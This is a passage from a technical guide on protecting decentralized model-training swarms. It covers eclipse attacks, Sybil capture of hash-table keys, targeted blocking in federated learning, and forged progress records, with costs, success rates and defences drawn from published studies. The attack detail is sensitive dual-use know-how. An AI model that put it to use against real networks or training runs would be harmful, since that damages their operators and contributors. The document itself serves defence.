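These fixes made the attack harder but still possible. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network*, estimated that isolating a node would take 304 addresses on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, and 720 on the main network, compared with two in the 2018 attack. Address limits account for only part of the increase, because the newer client also makes more connections and can find peers from a public list it downloads through the internet's name system (DNS).

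The second source, the DNS list, made a large difference. In 100 trials, Shi and colleagues filled half of the victim's saved peers with hostile entries and varied the hostile share of the DNS list. They captured all of the victim's outgoing connections in 44 trials. In the other 56, the victim found an honest peer through the DNS list 51 times and through its own table 13 times. When half of the DNS list was hostile, the attack succeeded in 8 of 20 trials. That rose to 19 of 20 when the researchers also occupied most of the free connection slots on honest nodes.

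The 95% figure comes from a staged test. The researchers simulated the hostile half of the list, which they estimate would take 100 days to achieve. They also switched off some address limits on their victims so that the test needed fewer addresses. Ethereum's security team still acknowledged the problem, and no final fix was out when the researchers wrote.

Prünster and colleagues' attack on IPFS is the most relevant to a training swarm, and it did not need a restart. It worked through libp2p, the networking library underneath IPFS. The library's connection manager scored each connection for usefulness and, whenever there were more than 900, closed the lowest-scoring ones until 600 remained. Hostile peers could raise their scores by sending unrequested data or offering to relay traffic. The victim then disconnected its honest neighbours, which also disappeared from its routing table.

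The researchers ran the attack 100 times in the live network against newly started nodes of their own. Hostile peers filled every victim's routing table in under ten minutes, and about 75% of the victims lost all their honest connections within 50 minutes. After that, four hostile connections were enough to keep a node isolated, because the software contacted its bootstrap nodes again only when it had fewer than four connections.

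Attacking the bootstrap nodes cost less than attacking the whole network. IPFS shipped with eight, all run by one company, and a restarting node always went back to the same set. Prünster and colleagues put the running cost of attacking all eight at about €0.25 an hour, after less than €2,000 spent on preparing identities.

Version 0.5 of the software, released in April 2020, stopped dropping peers from the routing table just because a connection had closed. A test node running it still had honest peers in its table after 12 hours of attack, but a live bootstrap node lost more than half of its roughly 200 honest peers within an hour. Version 0.6 allowed at most three nodes per internet address into a routing table, which raised the cost of the attack more than a hundredfold. Version 0.7 then cut off clients too old to have the fixes. According to de Moura Netto, Cholez and Ignat (2025), in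 *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT*, this update mitigated the attack on peers. Their own attack hides records in the hash table and does not affect the victim's connections.

Hivemind also uses libp2p for its connections but keeps its own Kademlia routing table, so an operator can't assume that running a recent version of libp2p adds IPFS's address limits.

Many contributors to a training swarm are behind home routers that block incoming connections. An attacker cannot contact these peers directly but may still be able to eclipse them. *Are Unreachable Nodes Truly Safe?* (2026) describes a full eclipse of such nodes in Monero. The attacker planted its addresses in the peer lists of honest, reachable nodes, which passed them on to the target in routine exchanges. The target then chose all 12 of its outgoing connections from its own peer list, which these exchanges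 had helped fill with the attacker's addresses.

### What isolation does to training

An isolated training peer can do three kinds of damage, depending on what the attacker lets through.

A peer that has been cut off from the swarm may work from stale weights. Hivemind's optimizer makes a peer that has fallen behind download the current state from others, but the peer relies on shared progress records to detect that it is behind. If an attacker withholds those records, the peer keeps computing gradients for an outdated version of the model. In Node0-7.5B, an isolated new peer could even have copied its starting weights from the attacker. Pluralis-8B avoided this risk by using cloud snapshots.

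A peer that is cut off from the swarm may average only with hostile peers, which can move its weights anywhere. The damage spreads when the peer returns to an honest group. If one of its weights is wrong by 0.8 and it averages equally with 15 honest peers, all 16 end the round with an error of 0.05 in that weight. To prevent this, the swarm can treat any peer that returns with an old step number or an unexplained gap as a newcomer, which gets a fresh snapshot and has no influence on the average until it has caught up.

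A peer that is cut off may also fail to get its contribution to the rest of the swarm. The harm depends on who holds the data. If the swarm distributes examples at random, the missing ones resemble the rest, so the gradient is still right on average and the swarm only takes longer to fill a batch. If participants bring their own data, an attacker can influence what the model fails to learn by choosing which peers to cut off.

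Severi, Jagielski and colleagues measured this effect in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2022). In federated learning, participants train on private data and send updates to a central server, which averages them. The experiments had 60 or 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. Only 15 participants held examples of one chosen class, such as a particular digit or type of article. The attacker could not read the encrypted updates, but could see who took part in each round and could obtain the resulting model.

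The attacker tested each new model on examples of the chosen class and, if the model had improved, credited every participant in that round. After 30 rounds, the attacker began blocking updates from the participants with the highest average credit. This table gives the final accuracy on the chosen class.

| Data | Nothing blocked | Five participants blocked at random | Five blocked by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
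| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Clothing images (FashionMNIST) | 55% | 53% | 38% |
| Text articles (DBPedia) | 53% | 54% | 6% |

Blocking at random had almost no effect. Targeted blocking left the text model almost unable to recognize the class, while accuracy over all classes fell by only about 1% on average across the encrypted experiments. An operator who watched only the overall loss would probably have missed the attack. The attack was weak on the digit dataset, where the attacker had correctly identified fewer than five of the 15 relevant participants by round 30.

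Severi and colleagues propose a defence that uses the same ranking. The server identifies the participants who help most with a class and selects them more often. In one test on the text data, the attack cut accuracy on the class from 87% to 17%, and the defence raised it to 96%. The defence needs a server that chooses who takes part, and somebody has to decide in advance which classes to protect.

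These experiments used small models, a central server and a deliberately uneven split of the data, so the results are weak evidence about a language model trained by a swarm. The effect should be much weaker in runs like Pluralis-8B, where trainers hand out the data. It matters more for a swarm of hospitals or companies that each contribute private records.

For swarms without a server, *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Nita-Rotaru, 2023) distinguishes the communication network from the learning network, which consists of the peers that each participant learns from and shares its model with. Isolating one ordinary peer out of 330 removes a small part of the learning network, but isolating the last remaining peers of a pipeline stage, or a trainer that feeds data to many others, removes much more, so those are the peers to protect first.

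### Broadcasting through GossipSub

Some defences require every peer to receive the same message. In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, each peer broadcasts a hash of every slice of its gradient before sending the slices. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, so a peer cannot send one version to a reducer and another to a peer that checks it without detection. When a peer detects cheating, it broadcasts an accusation, and the others recompute the disputed result.

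Hashes and accusations are reliable only if all honest peers see the same ones. An attacker who controls a peer's connections can show it different hashes, block its accusations, or make its silence look like a refusal to follow the protocol. The other peers might then expel the victim.

GossipSub is libp2p's protocol for spreading such messages without a central server. For each topic, a peer keeps a mesh, a small set of neighbours (six by default) to which it forwards every message in full. About once a second, it also sends a list of recent message identifiers to some peers outside the mesh, and those peers can request any messages they have missed. If hostile neighbours in its mesh withhold a message, a peer can therefore still get it from peers outside the mesh.

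Each peer also scores its neighbours. A neighbour's score rises with time spent in the mesh and with being first to deliver valid messages. It falls if the neighbour sends invalid messages, delivers too few messages, or shares an IP address with many other peers. The peer removes neighbours with negative scores from its mesh and ignores those with very low scores. It never shares its scores, so hostile peers can't lower a victim's reputation by voting. The peer also reserves some places in its mesh for outgoing connections, so that incoming Sybils can't fill the whole mesh.

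*GossipSub* (Vyzovitis, Napora and colleagues, 2020) tested the protocol on more than 5,000 virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. In one test, Sybils joined at the same time as the honest peers, before anyone had a score. In another, they behaved well until their scores were high and then all stopped forwarding messages at once. The protocol withstood every attack tried, but its designers chose the attacks and tuned the scores.

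Kumar, von Hippel and colleagues (2022) later showed that the scores' effectiveness depends heavily on that tuning. In *Formal Model-Driven Analysis of Resilience of GossipSub to Attacks from Misbehaving Peers*, they built a mathematical model of the protocol and checked it with a theorem prover. The scores penalised bad behaviour as intended with the Filecoin network's settings, but with Ethereum's settings at the time, a peer could refuse to forward a topic's messages indefinitely and keep a positive score.

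The right scoring settings depend on how often honest peers send messages. Blockchain networks produce a steady stream, but a training swarm may be silent for several minutes and then send hundreds of hashes within seconds. Settings copied from a blockchain network could therefore punish honest peers for the quiet periods. Scoring also helps only if some of the peer's connections are honest, since otherwise every peer in its mesh will be hostile.

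### Choosing the defences

A newcomer's first contact with the swarm needs protection most urgently. The newcomer should contact several bootstrap nodes, combine their replies and connect to some peers from each. If an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling any one node, the chance of controlling three is 0.1%, provided the nodes are compromised independently. Three machines in one cloud account with one administrator password offer little more protection than one. The nodes should have different hosting companies and administrators, and preferably be on different networks. This requires a few small servers that are always online and monitored. IPFS had eight bootstrap nodes and was still vulnerable, because the same company operated all eight and they all ran the same flawed software.

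Limiting how many routing table entries can come from one block of IP addresses stops a single machine from filling a peer's table. Geth allows ten entries per /24 block, so an attacker would need addresses in at least 28 blocks to fill all 272 entries in a current Ethereum routing table. The limit also affects honest contributors who rent graphics cards from the same provider or share a university's address range. It is better to apply it to routing table entries and outgoing connections than to admission, so that a cluster of honest machines can still join without dominating any peer's table or connections. An operator can base the limit on how contributors are spread over address blocks on a normal day.

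Address blocks are only a rough sign of who is behind a connection. A botnet has addresses in many blocks, and an attacker like the one in Erebus can use addresses that belong to other people. Spreading outgoing connections across network providers as well as address blocks gives some protection against a hostile provider, but not if it is the contributor's own provider, since all of the contributor's traffic passes through it.

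A peer should favour old connections over new ones. It should drop a working neighbour only for a clear fault, never because a new peer offers more. The IPFS attack succeeded because a later component overrode this rule, so the operator has to check the routing table and every component that can close a connection. A peer should also cap incoming connections to leave room for outgoing ones. These rules leave fewer free slots for newcomers and let an attacker that joined early and behaved well keep its place. A peer can reduce the second risk by replacing one or two of its outgoing connections every few hours while keeping the rest.

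Home contributors who can't accept incoming connections may need a relay, a third machine that passes traffic between two peers. Encryption stops the relay from reading or changing the messages, but the relay can still drop them. A peer that reaches the whole swarm through one relay depends on whoever runs it, so it should have a second relay run by a different operator.

A peer can protect itself during a restart by saving the addresses of its longest-lasting outgoing connections to disk and trying them first when it restarts. In a swarm with high churn, many of these addresses will be out of date, and if an attacker has filled the list with hostile addresses, the attack continues after the restart. Shi and colleagues exploited this in Ethereum by filling the saved database in advance. A restarting peer should therefore take some of its connections from the saved list, some from the bootstrap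 nodes and some from another source. In a small swarm, that source could be a central peer list signed by the operator.

A few fixed connections to machines that the operator runs, like those in Pluralis-8B's middle stages, are a strong defense that takes few resources. To cut a peer off, an attacker would have to break or block those connections as well as surround the peer. However, the swarm depends more on the operator, and the operator's machines become more attractive targets.

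The last check compares a peer's progress with the swarm's through a channel outside the peer-to-peer network. Every few minutes, the operator can publish a signed statement on an ordinary website with the current step number, the approximate number of peers and a hash of the latest snapshot. Each peer compares these with its own view. This check detects isolation but does not end it. An attacker who blocks the website as well as the peers can still hide the isolation, so a peer that cannot get a fresh statement should treat that as a warning. Slow honest peers also fall behind, so the threshold for suspecting isolation needs some slack. In a run that averages every 20 steps, a reasonable starting threshold would be more than 20 steps behind on two checks in a row.

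A peer's clock needs a separate check. Marcus and colleagues moved an Ethereum node's clock forward, first by 25 seconds and later by several minutes. The node rejected honest messages as expired, and after three days its database had shrunk from several hundred thousand nodes to about a dozen. Hivemind's records also carry expiry times, so a peer whose clock runs too far ahead will discard live announcements. A peer can guard against this by using several independent time sources and raising an alert when they disagree, which adds almost no overhead.

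If the budget covers only some of these defenses, independent bootstrap nodes, a few fixed connections and the external progress check should come first. They need little tuning and protect newcomers, which are the easiest peers to isolate. Address limits come next, and are essential if the swarm admits peers without checking them.

### Signs in a peer's own logs

The number of open connections falls in an ordinary outage, but in an eclipse it can stay normal while hostile peers replace honest ones. Each log entry should therefore record the identity, address block and network provider at the other end, which side opened the connection and how long it has lasted. A sudden fall in the average age of connections is a warning sign, especially if the new ones are mostly incoming or come from a few address blocks. After a restart every connection is new, so the peer should compare them with its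 saved list instead. If none of the long-lasting peers on that list answers but dozens of unknown peers do, something is probably wrong.

The routing table gives another sign. Honest identifiers are random, so in a swarm of N peers, the expected number that share at least r leading bits with a given peer is about N / 2ʳ. With 330 peers and 12 bits, that is

330 / 4,096 ≈ 0.08

Among 330 honest peers, a few dozen will have one such neighbour by chance, but hardly any will have three. In the IPFS experiment, a victim's table had honest entries in about nine buckets before the attack. Afterwards, hostile peers filled 33 buckets, including many that should have been empty in a network of that size. A peer can run this test alone, but it should take N from the operator's signed statement because its own estimate may be based on information from hostile neighbours. The test won't detect an attacker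 who fills only the normally occupied buckets.

Training records can show signs that a peer has been isolated. The peer may record the same few partners in every round, even though the swarm is supposed to have hundreds of members. The swarm's total sample count may stop rising or grow at an unusually steady rate. The averaged weights the peer receives may differ from its own by much more than in earlier rounds. A peer that holds a full copy of the model can also measure the loss on a fixed set of examples before and after averaging, but a pipeline peer, which holds only part of the model, can't do this by itself.

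Each of these signs also has innocent causes, such as a software update that restarts half the swarm. Two or more signs together, or any one plus a failed progress check, justify taking the peer out of averaging. The peer should save its logs and current table before reconnecting, because a restart may erase the evidence of who surrounded it.

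## Protecting the records in the distributed hash table

A peer with honest neighbours can still get false information about the swarm, because most of that information comes from records that other nodes store. An attacker who runs all the nodes closest to a record's key controls that record for every reader, however carefully each reader has chosen its connections. The key here is the record's name, not one of the public or private keys that nodes use for signatures.

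### What one captured key affects

An attacker who captures a key in IPFS hides one file out of millions, but a training swarm has only a few important keys, and all its peers depend on them. A GitHub bug report shows one such key from December 2022, "hivemind-123_progress", under which the peers in a run recorded their progress. The key is the run's name with a fixed ending. Every new peer has to be able to work it out, so it can't be secret, and an attacker can prepare to capture it in advance.

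The damage depends on which records the attacker holds and on whether readers can recognise a forgery.

| Record | Holders hide it | Holders return an old copy | Holders forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | The swarm's total looks too low, so peers delay their optimizer step | The same delay, until the copy expires | Peers step too early, or conclude that they have fallen behind |
| Matchmaking | Peers miss each other and average in small groups or alone | Groups wait for members that have left | Fakes fill the group |
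| Peer announcement | Trainers send no data to a working peer | Trainers send data to a peer that has gone | Trainers send data to the attacker |

The holders can also give different readers different lists of records, even when every record is genuine. In a leaderless design, two peers with different lists will try to form different groups, and the round may fail for both.

Short-lived records speed up both the attack and the recovery. An IPFS record lasts up to 48 hours, so honest nodes that stored it before the attack keep supplying it for a while. Peers in Pluralis-8B renewed their announcements about every 30 seconds. With such short lifetimes, the copies on honest nodes disappear soon after an attacker takes over the key, and the swarm recovers quickly once honest nodes hold the key again.

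### How many identifiers an attacker needs

Suppose N honest nodes have random identifiers and one more node picks an identifier at random. Each of the N + 1 nodes is equally likely to be the closest to a given key, so the newcomer's chance is

1 / (N + 1)

An attacker can get closer to a key than every honest node by generating identifiers and discarding those that land too far away. With N honest nodes, this takes about N + 1 attempts on average for each identifier kept, if the nearest honest node is at its expected distance of 1/(N + 1) of the key space. To capture the key, the attacker needs one such identifier for each copy the network keeps. The table compares a swarm of 330 nodes, using Hivemind's default of five copies, with IPFS, which keeps 20 copies and had about 13,239 nodes when de Moura Netto and colleagues measured it.

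| | Training swarm | IPFS |
|---|---|---|
| Honest nodes | 330 | 13,239 |
| Copies of each record | 5 | 20 |
| Chance that a random identifier is the closest | 0.30% | 0.0076% |
| Attempts to get one place | 331 | 13,240 |
| Attempts to get every place | 1,655 | 264,800 |
| Computing time at 1.35 microseconds per attempt | 2 milliseconds | 0.4 seconds |

De Moura Netto and colleagues measured the time per attempt by generating pairs of cryptographic keys on an ordinary Intel processor. Some keys in the hash table have an honest node much closer than average. If that node were ten times closer, the attacker would need ten times as many attempts, which would still take about a fiftieth of a second in the training swarm.

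A real hash table can be much smaller than the one in this example. Each stage of Pluralis-8B kept its own hash table, and with 16 honest nodes in one of them, 85 attempts would be enough for an attacker to get all five places.

Generating identifiers is therefore no barrier to an attacker in a small swarm. The attacker still has to run the nodes and get them admitted, but needs very few. If a run used Pluralis' limit of five peers per account, stored five copies of each record and let peers choose their identifiers, a single account could hold every copy of the progress record.

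### Hiding files on IPFS

Three studies have tested this kind of attack on the live IPFS network, targeting only the researchers' own files. IPFS derives each node's identifier from its public key, so the researchers had to search for suitable identifiers.

In *Hardening of P2P networks’ stack against the Sybil attack*, Cholez, Ignat and De Moura Netto (2024) took an hour and a half to generate 20 identifiers on an eight-core desktop computer. This is much longer than the table suggests, partly because they wanted identifiers closer to the target file than the honest nodes are to 99.95% of all files, which is far closer than a typical file requires. They then ran 20 fake nodes from one internet address against Kubo, the main IPFS software, and hid the file in all 23 trials. Kubo applied its address limits to the routing table but not to the nodes it met during a lookup.

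An attack using 27 fake nodes with 27 addresses succeeded in 19 of 23 trials. In the four failures, the fake nodes intercepted 17 to 19 of the 20 copies, and the remaining honest copies let a reader find the file. A defender therefore needs only one honest holder, provided the reader reaches it and can recognise the right answer.

Sridhar, Ascigil and colleagues (2023), in *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System*, found that 45 fake nodes hid a file with 99% probability. In principle 20 are enough, but repeated lookups of a key don't always find the same 20 nodes, so some lookups also return honest nodes. Generating the 45 identifiers took under 12 seconds even for a simulated network of 30,000 nodes, and the rented machine that ran the fake nodes cost 16 cents an hour. For a file that was already available, 30% of lookups failed as soon as the attack began, and all failed after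 48 hours, when the last copies of its record on honest nodes had expired.

The fake nodes in these studies could hide a file but couldn't replace its contents. An IPFS file's key comes from a hash of the file, so anyone who downloads the file can check it against the key. A progress record can't be checked this way, because its key stays the same while its value changes every few seconds. The studies are good evidence that an attacker can take control of a key with few resources, but in a training swarm the attacker could do more with that key than the studies show.

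### Checking whether the nearest nodes look random

A node can use statistics to detect fake peers crowded around a key. Given the size of the network, it can calculate how many leading bits its 20 nearest results should share with the key and compare this with what it finds. The same reasoning applies to crowded buckets in a peer's routing table.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence turns the comparison into one number. If p(x) is the expected fraction of results sharing x leading bits and q(x) is the observed fraction, then

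D = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x))

The sum covers only the values of x that occur in the results. D is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. Cholez and colleagues give the expected counts below for a network of 13,239 nodes. The other columns are worked examples.

| Leading bits shared with the key | Expected among 20 nodes | Ordinary lookup | Crude attack | Disguised attack |
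|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 6.8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| 11 | 3.2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 13 | 0.8 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 14 or more | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Divergence | | 0.06 | 3.2 | 0.79 |

In the crude attack, all 20 nodes share 13 bits with the key, although only 4% would be expected to, so the sum has a single term, ln(1 / 0.04), or about 3.2.

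Sridhar and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.94, which in their tests on the live network missed 0.81% of attacks and raised a false alarm in 4.4% of lookups without an attack. They accepted the false alarms because the response does no harm. When the alarm goes off, the publisher stores the record on every node in a region around the key that should contain 20 honest nodes. An attacker can add fake nodes to the region but can't remove the honest nodes already there. Against 45 fake nodes, this response raised the share of successful downloads from 0.44% to 100%, but it took up to nine times as many lookups as usual.

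The method depends on a good estimate of the network's size. IPFS nodes estimate this by looking up random keys and measuring how densely nodes surround them. An attacker would need about as many fake nodes as there are nodes in the network to distort the estimate much. This protects a network of 13,000 nodes well, but in a swarm of 330, about 330 fakes would be enough. Peers in a swarm that small should take the size from the operator's signed statement instead.

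The threshold doesn't work in a small swarm either. If five fake nodes among 330 honest ones hold all five copies of a record, the other 15 of the 20 nearest nodes are still honest. In a typical layout the divergence is then only about 0.6, so the record is lost without triggering an alarm. A simpler test is to measure the distance from the key to the fifth-nearest node, which should average 5/331, or 1.5%, of the key space. If that distance is under 0.3%, something is probably wrong, because random identifiers would put five nodes that close to only about one key in 270. A swarm has so few important keys that an operator can check all of them every minute.

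### Attacks that stay below the threshold

The disguised attack in the table has a divergence of 0.79, so it passes the test even though 14 of the 20 nodes are fakes. De Moura Netto and colleagues used this weakness to place an average of about 14 fakes among the 20 nodes nearest a file while keeping the divergence below 0.85, which left a margin for differences in size estimates. The publisher detected no attack, so it stored 20 copies in the usual way and gave about 14 of them to fakes.

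Lookups could fail even with six honest copies available, because Kubo stopped searching once it had collected ten records, and a single fake node could supply ten false ones. A reader that reached a fake node early therefore stopped before it reached an honest holder. The researchers ran the attack on five files for 15 days. Nearly half of the lookups failed by the end of the second day, and from the tenth day the failure rate settled at about 80%. The rise was slow because routing tables favour nodes that have been online for a long time.

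Lowering the threshold would catch more of these attacks but also raise more false alarms. De Moura Netto and colleagues found that 11% of the 100 ordinary lookups they sampled already exceeded 0.94, more than twice the rate Sridhar and colleagues had reported.

With SR-DHT-Store, a publisher stores its record on every node within a certain distance of the key, whether or not it has detected an attack. If that gives fewer than 20 copies, it adds the next-nearest nodes until there are 20. To set the distance, the publisher asks ten random peers for the 20 nodes nearest to each of them, then averages the distances from each peer to the farthest of its 20. It refines this average with later lookups. The publisher can reuse the nodes it met during its ordinary lookup, so an established node contacts only about two more nodes per record than usual.

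Using an exact distance also avoids a rounding problem, because a region defined by shared leading bits can only double or halve in size. With 330 nodes, a region with four shared bits contains about 21 honest nodes, and one with five contains about ten.

The new way of storing records was not enough by itself, because the reader could still stop early.

| Publishing method | Reading method | Successful lookups under the active attack |
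|---|---|---|
| Detection and wider storage (Sridhar and colleagues) | Standard | 18% |
| SR-DHT-Store | Standard | 28% |
| SR-DHT-Store | Stop after 50 records | 88% |
| SR-DHT-Store | Stop after 200 records | 100% |
| SR-DHT-Store | Three separate lookup paths | 100% |

Each figure comes from only 25 lookups of five files, so a measured 100% is compatible with a true rate of around 89%. The fakes were designed to defeat the older defence, and an attacker who had studied the new one might do better. Even so, the large gap between 28% and the last two rows is convincing evidence that a swarm has to protect reading as well as writing. In 2023, Sridhar and colleagues expected their defence to be in the next release of the official IPFS software, but neither study's defence had been added by the time de Moura Netto and colleagues published their results in 2025.

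### S/Kademlia and the choice of identifiers

The separate lookup paths come from S/Kademlia, a hardened version of Kademlia that Ingmar Baumgart and Sebastian Mies proposed in 2007. It has three main parts, each of which protects against a different threat.

**Identifiers derived from public keys.** A node's identifier is the hash of its public key, and the node signs its messages with the matching private key so that other nodes can check that it owns the identifier. This stops a node from impersonating another or choosing an identifier directly, but an attacker can still generate key pairs until one hashes to an identifier close enough to its target. IPFS already had this protection during all the attacks described above.

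A network can require each node to solve a computational puzzle before others accept its identifier. For example, the node might have to find a key pair whose hash, when hashed again, starts with a set number of zeros. If this takes one machine a minute, then by the earlier arithmetic an attacker with a similar machine would need about 28 hours to capture a key in a swarm of 330 nodes, compared with 184 days in IPFS. The puzzle has to be part of generating the key pair, because an attacker who can choose identifiers first and solve the puzzles afterwards needs to solve only five, which takes five minutes. Sridhar and colleagues reject puzzles for IPFS because the attack needs so few identities and because weak devices would struggle with them. The second objection matters less in a swarm whose members all own graphics cards.

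**Disjoint lookup paths.** The reader runs several lookups for the same key, keeps their results apart and never contacts the same node in two of them. One hostile node can then mislead only its own path. If 20% of nodes are hostile and a path passes through three nodes, a single path avoids all hostile nodes with a probability of 0.8³, or 51%. The probability that at least one of three paths does so is

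1 − (1 − 0.8³)³ ≈ 88%

Lookups over disjoint paths contact about two and a half times as many nodes, 55.7 instead of 21.9 in the IPFS measurements. Disjoint paths can't help if every holder of the record is hostile, because all the paths lead to the same holders, which is why they worked in combination with wider storage in the experiment. The original IPFS design called for disjoint paths, but Kubo merges the results of its parallel queries into one list.

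BitTorrent ties identifiers to internet addresses instead. Its specification *BEP 0042* requires the first 21 bits of an identifier to match a hash of the node's address and a number from 0 to 7, so each address allows eight possible beginnings. This is a serious obstacle in a large network, but in a swarm of 330 nodes an attacker would need only about 1,655 / 8, or 207, addresses to capture five copies, and one block of 256 neighbouring addresses would usually be enough. The rule also needs a limit of one node per address, because it leaves most of the later bits free and an attacker with one suitable address could otherwise run any number of nodes close to the key. That limit would exclude honest contributors who share an address behind one router.

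### What Hivemind checks

Hivemind's hash table was designed for speed, and many of its safety features are optional. The latest release listed on PyPI in 2026 was 1.1.12. Hivemind's documentation gives the following defaults, which operators should check against their installed version.

| Feature | Default | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Node identifier | Random, but the node can set it | An attacker may not even need to search for one |
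| Copies of each record | 5 | Five well-placed nodes can hold them all |
| Nodes considered in a lookup | The 20 nearest | Reading is broader than writing |
| Record validators | None | A plain hash table accepts unsigned records |
| Conflicting versions | The later expiry time wins | A long expiry time gives a record priority |
| Reading a value | Any version that has not expired | The search can end at an outdated copy |

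A Hivemind node's identifier in the hash table is separate from the cryptographic identity it uses for connections, and the documentation describes no rule linking the two. Hivemind is weaker than IPFS in this respect. An operator can add a rule that each node checks before adding another to its routing table, but this requires changing the code on every peer.

The documentation is inconsistent about the default number of copies. The function's default is 5, but the description of the same setting says it defaults to the bucket size, which is 20. It is safer to set the number explicitly. Raising it to 20 adds little overhead because the records are so small, and in a stage with 16 nodes it would put a copy on every node. As Sridhar and colleagues point out, an attacker can respond to more copies with more fakes, but in a swarm with admission control it is much harder to get 20 peers admitted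 than 5.

A peer that writes a record to the table can't tell from the node's reply whether the node has kept it. The call returns "true" if the node reports success, but a hostile node can report success and throw the record away. Hivemind temporarily excludes nodes that don't respond, but a hostile node that responds promptly without the record stays in the search.

Hivemind's signature validator protects records whose key or subkey contains the owner's public key. Subkeys let each peer have its own entry under a shared key, as in the progress record. Only someone with the matching private key can change a protected entry. The signature also covers the expiry time, so a peer storing an entry cannot extend its life. The progress record in the GitHub report ends with such a signature, so the training code adds this protection, which a plain hash table lacks by default.

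A signature proves which peer wrote a record, but that peer may have lied about its progress, and an attacker with many identities can sign a false record with each of them. Signatures also don't guarantee delivery. Peers that store records can drop those written by certain peers and pass on the rest, and every record that arrives will still have a valid signature.

Each peer can check for a missing entry by reading its own record back through the hash table. Hostile peers holding the record could recognise its author and return it only to them, so the operator should also run a few ordinary-looking peers that read all the entries and compare them with the list of admitted peers. An entry may also be missing because its author's connection has failed. If several peers are missing from the records but still respond to direct messages, the peers holding those records are the likely cause.

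The schema validator checks that a record has the right form. For example, it can require a step number to be a non-negative integer, or an entry to have a public key in its subkey. This protects the shared key as well as its entries. According to the documentation, a node that already holds an ordinary value under a key ignores new subkeys that expire before that value. Without a schema, one misplaced value could therefore keep all the peers from recording their progress on that node.

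The documentation mentions no upper limit on how far ahead a record may expire. Entries that peers renew every 30 seconds don't need to last for hours, so a validator can reject any that expire more than two or three minutes ahead. This also limits how long a hostile peer can keep serving an old copy. The limit should leave some room for inaccurate clocks, or it will exclude honest peers.

Code that reads coordination records should request the latest version, even though accepting any unexpired version is much faster according to the documentation. It should also combine the entries from several holders, because stopping at the first answer would recreate the weakness that the active attack exploited in Kubo.

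### Why sums and maximums need limits

The progress record in the GitHub report contained the peer's step number (24), its count of accumulated samples, its speed of about 10 samples per second and the time. The peer supplied all of these values itself. The other peers add up the sample counts to decide when a batch is full, and take the highest step number as the swarm's current step, so a single false entry can greatly affect both results.

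The maximum of the peers' reported steps is easy to distort. Suppose 15 peers are at step 812 and one reports step 9,000. If peers use the plain maximum, the other 15 will calculate that they are far behind and try to download a newer state. That state either doesn't exist or comes from the peer that sent the false report. The attacker needs only one identity for this, so a defence that relies on an honest majority doesn't help.

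A peer can guard against falsely high step numbers in two simple ways. It can ignore the few highest reports and use, say, the fifth-highest, which four false entries can't raise above the highest number an honest peer has reported, though it then learns about a new step slightly later. It can also reject any step number that the swarm couldn't have reached since the operator's last signed progress statement. The second check works however many identities the attacker has, so it's the better choice where such a statement exists.

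A false sample count can make a stage take an optimizer step too early. In Pluralis-8B, a stage steps after 2,048 samples, so each peer in a stage of 16 would process 128 on average. If one peer falsely reported 2,048, the stage would reach the threshold immediately, and the other peers would step with gradients from too few samples. Training would become noisier, and the run would use up its planned number of steps on less data than intended. Capping each peer's count at 512, four times the average, would limit one false entry to a quarter of the threshold.

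A fixed cap penalises unusually fast contributors, so it is better to set each peer's cap at its measured speed multiplied by the time since the last step, with some allowance for variation. The speed must come from a source other than the peer's own record, such as the trainers that send it data. The combined total also needs a limit, because an attacker with ten identities could keep each one just below its individual cap. If the total rises much faster than the known hardware allows, the peers should wait a minimum time before stepping.

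The schema validator can enforce fixed limits on single entries and should reject infinite values, since one infinite speed makes the sum of all speeds infinite. Limits that depend on time or on other peers belong in the code that reads the records.

These measures don't help when the peers storing records hide them, which makes the total sample count too low. A swarm therefore also needs a maximum waiting time, after which peers step with the samples they have, so that hiding records can slow the run but not stop it.

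### Arranging storage in a small swarm

The most effective change is to stop attackers from choosing their nodes' positions in the table. If an admission server already approves every peer, it can assign each one a random identifier and sign a certificate that links the identifier to the peer's public key. Other nodes check the certificate before they store anything on the peer or accept its answers. An attacker with 66 of 330 nodes would then have a 0.03% chance of holding all five copies of a given record. An attacker with half of the nodes would have a 3% chance, or less than one in a million if the network kept 20 copies instead of five.

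The identifier has to stay with the account. If a peer could get a new one by leaving and rejoining, an attacker would keep rejoining until it drew an identifier it could use.

A swarm that has no admission server to issue certificates can instead change its nodes' identifiers every day. The operator publishes a fresh random number, and each node's new identifier is the hash of that number and the node's public key. The swarm accepts only public keys it registered before the announcement, because an attacker could otherwise generate keys afterwards until some produced the identifiers it wanted. Sridhar and colleagues consider the overhead of a related scheme, which moves nodes whenever a new one joins, too high for IPFS. A training swarm's records are tiny and expire within minutes, so moving them once a day adds almost no overhead.

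The operator can also keep a copy of every coordination record on a few of its own machines. Peers write each record to these machines as well as to the nodes nearest its key, and read from both. Fake nodes around the key then can't hide a record as long as one of the machines is reachable. This is a sensible first step because it takes less work than changing how identifiers are made, although the operator could then hide records itself. Once the operator's machines hold every important record, the hash table is mostly a backup, and the operator may prefer to replace it with a central store, as Pluralis did for its 13-billion-parameter run.

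## Keeping averaging rounds from stalling

A peer with honest neighbours and correct records can still lose a round, because averaging needs every member of the group to act within the same minute or two. An attacker can therefore do damage just by being late, without sending any wrong numbers.

### What one failing peer costs the others

A round in a middle stage of Pluralis-8B had about 16 peers, including the four Pluralis machines that served as reducers. According to Avraham and colleagues, the peers sent their slices in chunks of about 2 megabytes, and the reducers averaged and returned each chunk separately.

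| Step | What goes wrong | Cost to the other peers | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matchmaking | An expected peer does not declare itself | All wait until the 40-second window closes | Its record spreads slowly through the hash table |
| Sending | A sender goes silent | Reducers wait up to 30 seconds for its next chunk, then drop it for that round | A home router restarts |
| Sending | A sender is slow but never silent | Every chunk arrives late for everyone | Someone in the house is uploading a video |
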